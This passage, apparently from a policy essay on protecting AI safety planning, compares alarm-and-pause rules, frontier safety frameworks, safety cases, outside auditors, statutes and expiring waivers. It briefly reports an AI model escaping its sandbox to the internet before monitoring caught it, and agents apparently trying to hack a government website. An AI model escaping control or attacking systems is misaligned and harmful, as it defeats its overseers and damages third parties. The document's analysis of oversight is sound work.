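OpenAI's new rule for alarms is stronger because it makes stopping the default. The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must then pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Fortune (2026) reported. Columbia's engineers, by contrast, had to show that there was a danger. An agent could still do a lot of damage in an hour, but in September the alarm came within 15 minutes. By November, a central system could cut off a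 run's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Commitments made in advance

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy that ties safeguards to capability levels set in advance. People find it easier to agree on a limit before a launch depends on it. The framework protects planners' authority, because managers would have to break or rewrite a public rule to skip a safeguard. It can also give planners a deadline, because the safeguards have to be ready before a model reaches the specified capability level. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in 2023, recommended such policies partly to prepare for risks before they arise.

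OpenAI's framework has two levels. The company must have enough safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and also while it is developing a "Critical" one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designates Astra as the company's first Critical model because, with suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own.

The threshold partly worked. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached it, and the company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI had planned when to act, but many of its research runs with Astra were still on hold 11 days later because the secure systems they needed weren't ready. It is unknown whether urgent demand had delayed work on those systems.

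Developers also rewrote their frameworks as their models improved:

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk; allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the insider threats that its security must withstand at one level |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation as a risk |
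| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause alone if safeguards fell short; promised regular risk reports |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required more monitoring, security and evidence of alignment during training |

Both of OpenAI's 2025 changes loosened its framework. The company said it would handle persuasion through other policies, but Marchetti (2026) points out in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that the change still draws criticism. Google added a similar risk five months later, so at least one large competitor thought it worth tracking.

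Anthropic made its May 2025 change about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used that level of safeguards. The framework required the company to add protections at launch, but the company had just made them easier to meet. Its change in February 2026 was larger. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would move ahead. That may be true, but the original commitment was valuable because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. In exchange, outsiders got the risk reports, including the one that METR reviewed.

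Competition explains these changes better than user demand does, since both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's argument are about rivals. A developer could still make its commitments harder to loosen under pressure from competitors or users. For example, it could delay any weakening by six months, so that the change couldn't apply to a model about to launch, while letting stronger safeguards take effect immediately.

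State law now makes some changes to developers' safety policies more visible, though developers may still weaken those policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to explain any important change within 30 days. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with this law and with European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reassesses its reports on its most capable models at least every six months and the framework itself at least once a year.

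A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long used similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behavior nobody has seen before.

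September's escape shows how a safety case can help. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did catch the escape. Because the company had written both assumptions down, it knew which part of its argument had failed and what to fix before restarting. But safety cases take experts a lot of time. If the same few people write cases for current runs and plan for later models, the cases could displace the planning.

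### Outside assessors and auditors

Outsiders have no product to launch, and they can notice when a developer stops doing work it had promised. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

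A third arrangement comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
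|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each group | Unclear |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Unclear |
| Who can end it | Presumably either side | Presumably either side | The company, since the commitment is voluntary |

Anthropic's arrangement gives assessors the most freedom. The company held a veto over METR's review of its risk report, but has given up that veto for the resident staff. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. OpenAI's agreement brings in more groups with different skills, but an agreed scope can leave out whatever has gone wrong. A request to delay publication could also matter a lot, because a model may be on sale within weeks.

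OpenAI also let in Transluce, which had embarrassed the company in September by reporting that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote about it. The invitation may show that OpenAI accepts criticism, but it could also make Transluce more cautious if it wants to keep its access.

No law requires Anthropic to keep METR, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away because regulators have a legal right to be there. METR's arrangement is therefore safest while nobody has found anything terrible. The risk of public embarrassment gives it some protection, since ending it right after a critical report would look suspicious.

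Companies must hire the accord's auditors by December 31, but minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. If the standards cover only existing models, auditors will have no reason to ask about planning for later ones. The standards could instead require each safety team to record how many hours it planned to spend on future systems and how many it spent. Auditors can check those records without judging whether the plans are good.

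### Laws and expiry dates

A law can protect a unit from the leader it reports to. When Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon's innovation offices in January 2026, Breaking Defense reported that he acknowledged he couldn't change who two of the office heads reported to, because Congress had set that by statute. The Office of Net Assessment, by contrast, drew its duties from one of the Pentagon's own directives.

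But a law may protect little beyond what it names. Congress requires the Pentagon to have an independent test office, and Hegseth justified cutting most of its staff by pointing to "non-statutory functions", according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. The Pentagon then stopped publishing the office's reports on weapons tests (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). A law to protect planning would need to specify a minimum staff, a budget and a public report.

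Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI now wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The company also argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI's obvious interest in rules that would also slow its rivals doesn't make the argument wrong. A common rule is probably the only protection here that deals directly with competition.

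A waiver with an expiry date lets users have a tool they urgently need now, on the condition that it gets a proper review later. Suppose a command gets an AI agent under a 180-day waiver. The agent goes out of service on day 181 unless somebody has reviewed it and renewed the approval. The people who want to keep using it therefore have a reason to ask for the review, which otherwise nobody would push for.

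Without such dates, waivers can go unreviewed for years, as they did in the shuttle program. When Columbia flew, 3,233 of its most critical components had waivers from NASA's requirements, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Pentagon must tell Congress how long it expects a waiver of its autonomous weapons review to last, but an expected end date is a weaker safeguard than automatic expiry.

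Renewal can become routine, though. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Lawmakers may have judged the powers useful, but agencies had also built their work around them. A popular AI tool with an expiry date could easily become permanent in the same way.

Reviews could also take up the time they are supposed to protect. If an office approves ten urgent tools a month for six months each and renews them all, it will face 40 reviews a month early in the third year. If it retires half of the tools at each review, it will never face more than 20 a month. Expiry dates are therefore only practical if the office is willing to retire tools, or if it sets expiry dates only for tools whose mistakes are hard to reverse.

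### Workarounds and other objections

Managers often get around a veto by relabeling a problem. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, foam from another shuttle's tank hit one of its boosters. Classifying this as an in-flight anomaly would have required managers to deal with it before the next launch. They assigned it for study instead, and shuttles kept flying. An AI developer could similarly describe a new model as a minor update, or test it in a way that keeps its score below a threshold. Outside assessors can help by checking the classification as well as the safeguards.

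The surveys of shadow AI suggest that a veto over tools people want also encourages them to use unapproved ones. This objection is much weaker for a veto over training, because clinicians and soldiers cannot train a frontier model themselves, and users barely noticed OpenAI's pauses. Developers can therefore give safety staff strong powers over unreleased models without creating much shadow use, while keeping reviews of ordinary products quick.

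Separate planners can lose touch with the people they are planning for. A group that never met ChatGPT's users would have had little chance of predicting how attached some would become to GPT-4o. Planners could spend a few months each year with a product team or a unit in the field, with their return to planning guaranteed. Without that guarantee, they would probably end up staying to work on the first urgent project.

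Reserving capacity for planning also makes users wait longer. Letting planning jobs go first can delay users less than a fixed reserve, provided there isn't much planning work. In the earlier example of a review team with urgent work at 80 percent of capacity, planning jobs would take about 1.1 weeks and urgent jobs 11, compared with 20 weeks for both with the reserve. However, this rule would give everyone a reason to call their own request planning.

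Protection can also preserve work that isn't worth doing. Part of Grassley's complaint about the Office of Net Assessment was that nobody had scrutinized its work enough, and a planning unit that never has to satisfy users could easily drift into writing reports for itself. Outside reviewers should check the unit's work every year or two and be able to recommend closing it. Since even the best plan for a model that doesn't exist yet has no users, they shouldn't judge the unit by how many people use its work.

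| Structure | Channel it blocks | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved resources | Staff, money and computing power | Ciba Vision's research budget; OpenAI's monitoring | Vague promises, as with Superalignment; empty posts |
| Separate unit with senior backing | Time and attention | At least 14 of 15 company projects succeeded | Isolation; closure when the sponsor loses interest |
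| Independent authority to stop | Authority | SUBSAFE's long record; weaker evidence from NASA | Leaders overrule it, or managers relabel the problem |
| Commitments made in advance | Authority, and time if they set a deadline | Astra triggered stricter safeguards | Developers loosen them as models improve |
| Outside assessors | None directly, but they can expose losses in all three | Too new to judge | The company controls access and can end it |
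| Legal mandate | Authority and, if the law specifies them, resources | Hegseth could not change two offices' reporting lines | Leaders cut whatever the law doesn't name |
| Expiry dates | Authority, by ending waivers | Mostly indirect, from waivers that nobody reviewed | Routine renewal; reviews that take time from planning |
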